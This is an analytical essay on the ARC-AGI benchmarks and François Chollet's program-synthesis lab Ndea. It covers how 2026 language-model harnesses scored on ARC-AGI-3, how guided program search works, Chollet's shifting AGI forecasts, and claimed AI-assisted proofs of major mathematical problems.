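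Models already had some of the ability they seemed to lack, but the harness hid it by making them forget. They also gained some new ability, since Astra beat Sol by a wide margin under the same conditions. It is less clear how much of this gain is fluid intelligence, because a laboratory could have its models practise on thousands of games it made itself, much as the Foundation believes happened with the grid puzzles. The Foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of such practice. This makes the high scores more impressive than those on ARC-AGI-2, but practice on a wide enough range of games could still have contributed to them.

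The Foundation replies that it never meant an ARC score to certify AGI. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a forum summary of another of his talks, had already warned that a high score does not show a system is AGI and that the tests measure incremental progress. In the technical report, the Foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that the gap will move as AI improves. It plans another test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a system fails at something ordinary people can learn, it lacks some part of general intelligence, but a system that succeeds may still lack something the test does not cover.

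The Foundation had been less careful in earlier statements. It wrote on a preview-period page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, that AGI could be declared once a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In April 2026 it called ARC-AGI-3 the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series. A reader who combined these statements could reasonably take a score of 99.9% to mean that AGI had been reached.

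RHAE measures only one kind of efficiency, in one kind of game. It leaves out how much practice a model had beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence includes, and what the run cost. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers less than $20 a game.

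## Is program synthesis with meta-learning the way to AGI, as Ndea bets?

Chollet's proposal starts from an assumption he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. He thinks most of what looks new is a recombination of a fairly small number of building blocks, just as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads and some mirrors. Deep Learning with Python gives the example of someone from the 17th century who sees a jet plane and makes some sense of it using ideas they already have, describing it as a large, loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings.

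If this is right, an intelligent system has to extract reusable blocks, which Chollet calls abstractions, from its experience and combine them on the spot when something new comes up. He thought deep learning could extract abstractions, though it needed far too much data, but didn't combine them on the spot. The hypothesis is hard to test because almost any two things are alike in some respect. It is more useful as a principle for designing AI systems.

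### Two kinds of abstraction

Type 1 abstraction compares things by their degree of similarity. For example, someone who keeps finding beetles in a garden will start to group them by how they look, soon form a rough picture of each kind, and match each new beetle to the closest picture. This kind of abstraction is quick and approximate, and it needs many examples to become reliable.

Type 2 abstraction means checking whether two things have exactly the same structure, regardless of how they look. Suppose one program adds up the prices of all unpaid orders and another adds up the weights of all unsent parcels. A programmer needs only these two examples to see that both programs go through a list, keep the items that meet a condition and add up one number from each, so a single general function can replace them.

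Chollet says deep learning is good at Type 1 and has almost no ability to produce Type 2. His textbook uses sorting to show the difference. A neural network that learns to sort five numbers needs an enormous amount of training data and still makes occasional mistakes, and it has to be retrained on even more data to sort ten. A few lines of Python will sort a list of any length. But a network is better at recognising handwritten digits, because it can learn from examples, while a programmer might write thousands of lines of rules and get 90% of the digits right.

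Chollet concedes that the two types are ends of a spectrum, and that a network can imitate an exact procedure to some extent. The sorting example is also weaker now that models commonly write and run code, because a model that sorts poorly can still write a correct sorting program. Chollet himself put language models' accuracy at adding numbers at about 70%, but excluded models that hand the sum to a Python program.

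People use both types together. In their October 2024 notes, Knoop and Chollet point out that a chess player calculates only a few of the possible moves step by step, and uses intuition from past games to choose them. Chollet wants to build a system that does the same with programs.

### How the proposed system would work

The Decoder describes the system in the talk as a meta-learner that works like a programmer. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, so each solved task makes later ones easier. The system would have a library of building blocks, some ordinary code and some small neural networks. For each new task, a neural network picks out promising blocks, and a search tries combinations of them until it finds a program that reproduces the task's examples. When the system keeps writing the same sequence of steps, it turns the sequence into a new block and adds it to the library, where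 every copy of the system can use it.

Imagine a grid puzzle with a five-step solution: find the separate shapes, pick the largest, cut it out, mirror it and recolour it. With 100 blocks in the library and no guidance, the search faces 100 choices at each step:

```
No guidance                          100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100  =  10,000,000,000
Network keeps 5 blocks at each step  5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5            =  3,125
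One block replaces three steps       5 × 5 × 5                    =  125
```

The last line is for the case where earlier puzzles also required cutting out the largest shape, so the system has already stored those three steps as one block. The new program is then only three blocks long.

The search will also fail, however long it runs, if the network leaves out the right block at any step. A network that keeps the right block 90% of the time at each step would keep every block needed for a five-block program 59% of the time, compared with 73% for a three-block program. So a good library makes the search more reliable as well as shorter. A practical system would also need to widen the search when the network's first suggestions failed.

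Early results on ARC-AGI-1 show how much the guidance matters. The winner of the 2020 contest scored 19% with brute-force search. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, checked them against the demonstrations and scored 43%. Knoop estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, because each gain in accuracy required several times as many programs as the last. Later systems scored much higher with far fewer programs, mainly because their models made better guesses.

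None of the parts of Ndea's approach is new. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search through Go moves, though people had written the search procedure by hand. DreamCoder, a research system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, used a network to guide program search and added recurring pieces of its solutions to a library. Chollet described much the same mixture of learned intuition and explicit algorithms in his 2017 essay *The Future of Deep Learning*. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can keep improving across many kinds of task without people choosing its building blocks, which is what Ndea set out to do.

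### What has Ndea produced?

Chollet left Google after ten years and announced Ndea with Knoop on 15 January 2025. According to Ndea, the name combines the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning), and the lab's first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis. In the talk, according to getAbstract, the milestone is mastering ARC-AGI from scratch, which would be the first test of that combination.

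In The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, Chollet gives Ndea "a small but real chance" of building AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving.

By December 2026 Ndea appeared to have published no system, technical paper or ARC score. Its public output was mostly interviews with other researchers in program synthesis, including one with Ellis about DreamCoder in April 2026. Two years without published results is not a sign of failure for a small laboratory doing basic research, but it means that all the evidence about the bet comes from other people's systems. Other teams also nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 before Ndea showed a result on any version of the test.

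### The 2026 interview and the date of AGI

Chollet described a more radical plan in March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, in an interview for the Y Combinator Startup Podcast, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. The episode notes list a segment on replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs. Deep learning fits a curve to data by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the fit. According to a machine-made summary by Summify, Ndea instead wants to find the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, using a method called "symbolic descent".

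Suppose the data are the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through all three points and still take any value beyond them. The rule "double it and add one" is shorter than most alternatives and predicts 201 for an input of 100. The hope is that short models will need less data and generalise further. But symbols do not change gradually. Replacing "add" with "multiply" can ruin a nearly correct program, so the system cannot simply follow small improvements as gradient descent does.

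The episode notes also list a segment on whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. In Summify's account, Chollet means a small program that works on a large base of knowledge, so the 10,000 lines would include how the system learns but not what it has learned. If so, the idea is less surprising, because the code for training a language model can also be short, and nearly everything the model has learned is in its weights. Chollet's system would differ by needing much less data. Knoop used a similar figure in October 2024, when he said that a 7-billion-parameter model and under 10,000 lines of code could beat ARC, but he was talking about the test, not AGI.

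Chollet's view of when AGI will arrive seems to have changed a good deal. In the October 2024 notes, he said that even after a massive jump to systems that build their own models, AGI would be "a very long way off". In his 2025 textbook, he gave no date for AGI but expected interest in guided program search to grow over the next 10 to 20 years. The March 2026 interview has a segment titled "AGI by 2030?", and according to Summify's summary, he predicted AGI around 2030, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. The summary uses both "by 2030" and the weaker "as early as 2030", so "around 2030" is about as precisely as we can safely state his forecast.

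Summify also reports that he gave Ndea's approach a 10 to 15% chance of success. If both figures are right, he probably expects someone else to reach AGI first, by a different method. According to the same summary, he said the field's current approach produces real progress but may not be the best one. In the 2025 talk, he argued that the field had to change direction to reach AGI at all. By 2026 his main complaint seems to have been that the usual direction was wasteful, which is a much weaker criticism.

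### Programs written by language models

The best recent evidence for program synthesis comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize examined how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played them when it reached record scores in September 2026. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan moves. This is close to what Chollet said a system should do with a new problem.

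*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes the method explicit. For example, in a game where a red bar disappears when the player's blue square touches a yellow patch, the model first decides which cells make up the square, the patch and the bar. It then writes a program that predicts the next screen after each move, and tests the program against the moves it has already made. If a prediction is wrong, it revises the program. Once the program is good enough, the model can plan by trying out hundreds of moves in it without making any in the real game. This is a large advantage because the benchmark counts only real moves.

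Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with OpenAI's own memory settings. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This raised the scores somewhat but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Writing programs does not guarantee a good score, however. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two other systems that wrote code for the public games in July 2026. OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites a program of the game and looks for faults in it, scored 78.4% at a cost of $1,040. A system by Ruiyang Yu and colleagues, which keeps its account of the game and its plans in readable Python files, scored 19.8% for $115. The systems differ in so many ways that it is impossible to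 tell from their scores which part matters. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) raises this problem about his earlier agent, which combined a program of the game with regular simplification and exact checks against past moves.

All these results are awkward for Chollet in another way, because the systems that write the programs are language models. His textbook said that such models could fetch and reuse functions they had memorised but were still entirely incapable of combining them into new programs for the situation at hand. Astra and Schema show that this is no longer true, at least when a model can check its work and try again, and neither required replacing the neural network with a different kind of learner.

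Chollet can fairly answer, as he could about o3, that he never ruled out language models as a component, and that these models also went through reinforcement learning and worked at length on each game. Schema resembles his design, since the language model suggests programs and the recorded moves show which ones fail. But if a language model that can run code counts as program synthesis, the large laboratories are already pursuing his idea, and Ndea needs another justification for its separate bet.

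The two candidates are the growing library and efficiency. An ARC-AGI-3 score rewards a system for using what it learned on earlier levels of the same game, but it does not measure whether finishing one game makes the next one easier. The results above are therefore evidence for building programs, but they provide little evidence about meta-learning.

### Learning from little data

AlexNot, Case and Danger's system without a neural network, is the clearest example of how little computation symbolic search can need. It evolves a population of programs, favouring those that describe a puzzle's demonstrations briefly and accurately, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It uses about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle and could get through all 240 contest puzzles in under five minutes. A variant recovered known differential equations from small amounts of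 noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business, so the approach is not limited to coloured grids.

Its 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles is far below the scores above 90% that language models reached in 2026. The better argument for Chollet is that AlexNot and NVARC's neural system did better together than either did alone, which fits his view that the two kinds of abstraction complement each other. Case and Danger draw the same conclusion and say they don't want a return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot also depends on its authors' choice of pattern detectors. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, such built-in knowledge counts against a system, and he wants future systems to learn their building blocks with little human help.

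Small neural networks complicate the argument for program synthesis. The 76-million-parameter model that Faisal mentions scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 without pre-training on internet text, and NVARC's main model was more than 50 times as large. This supports Chollet's claim that a system can learn to solve new puzzles without absorbing most of the internet, but it does not show that the system needs symbolic programs, since a small network can be efficient too. Vakde, whose small network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, is testing how little data today's deep learning needs. The same model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, so it still did poorly on harder puzzles.

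People still do this far more cheaply. ARC Prize calculated that a human tester's brain used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per ARC-AGI-3 game, compared with a bill of about $340 for Astra. The comparison favors people because Astra's bill covers much more than electricity, while the human figure leaves out food, wages and years of growing up. Even a much fairer comparison would probably show a wide gap. Whether the gap matters depends on what AGI is for. A company that wants a piece of work done will care about the price, which has been falling quickly, but a researcher who wants AI to learn in a field with very little data can't solve the problem by spending more.

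### Has AI already made independent discoveries?

Ndea says it wants AI "capable of independent invention and discovery". It has no system to test against that goal, but in late 2026 language models produced results that can reasonably be called discoveries.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Faisal describes the proof as joint work, so it is better evidence that AI can contribute to invention than that it can invent independently.

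The ARC Prize Foundation also singled out OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. The Foundation thinks both proofs required the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games, such as planning and exploration. If that is right, skill at the games is somewhat relevant to real research.

Neither result came from a system built to Ndea's plan. Chollet said in the talk that search is what makes invention possible, and he could point out that these models probably tried and rejected many ideas along the way. He could also say, as Summify reports he did about coding, that current models do best where their answers can be checked automatically, and a formal proof is the ideal case. But program synthesis has the same limit, because a search for a program needs examples or some other test to determine when to stop. Ndea's approach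 would therefore not obviously do better in history or business strategy, where no such test exists.

The ARC Prize Foundation sees the remaining difference as an "invention gap". According to Faisal, the Foundation thinks AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, but still has to show it can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, is meant to measure this gap. In September the Foundation had said it was looking at how to test open-ended innovation, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and goals.

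The gap is easier to defend if it is about choosing problems than if it is about ideas. People had posed both mathematical questions long before any AI worked on them, and deciding which questions are worth asking is a large part of science. But mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and a proof that settles it very likely contains new ideas, though some of them may have been Alpöge's.

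A test of invention will also be hard to score. Each grid puzzle had one correct answer and each game had a winning state, but this test has to give credit for answers its designers did not think of. If the designers define a good invention in advance, developers can train for that definition, a shortcut Chollet was already warning about before the talk. The designers could use judges instead, but the scores would then depend on what the judges find original.
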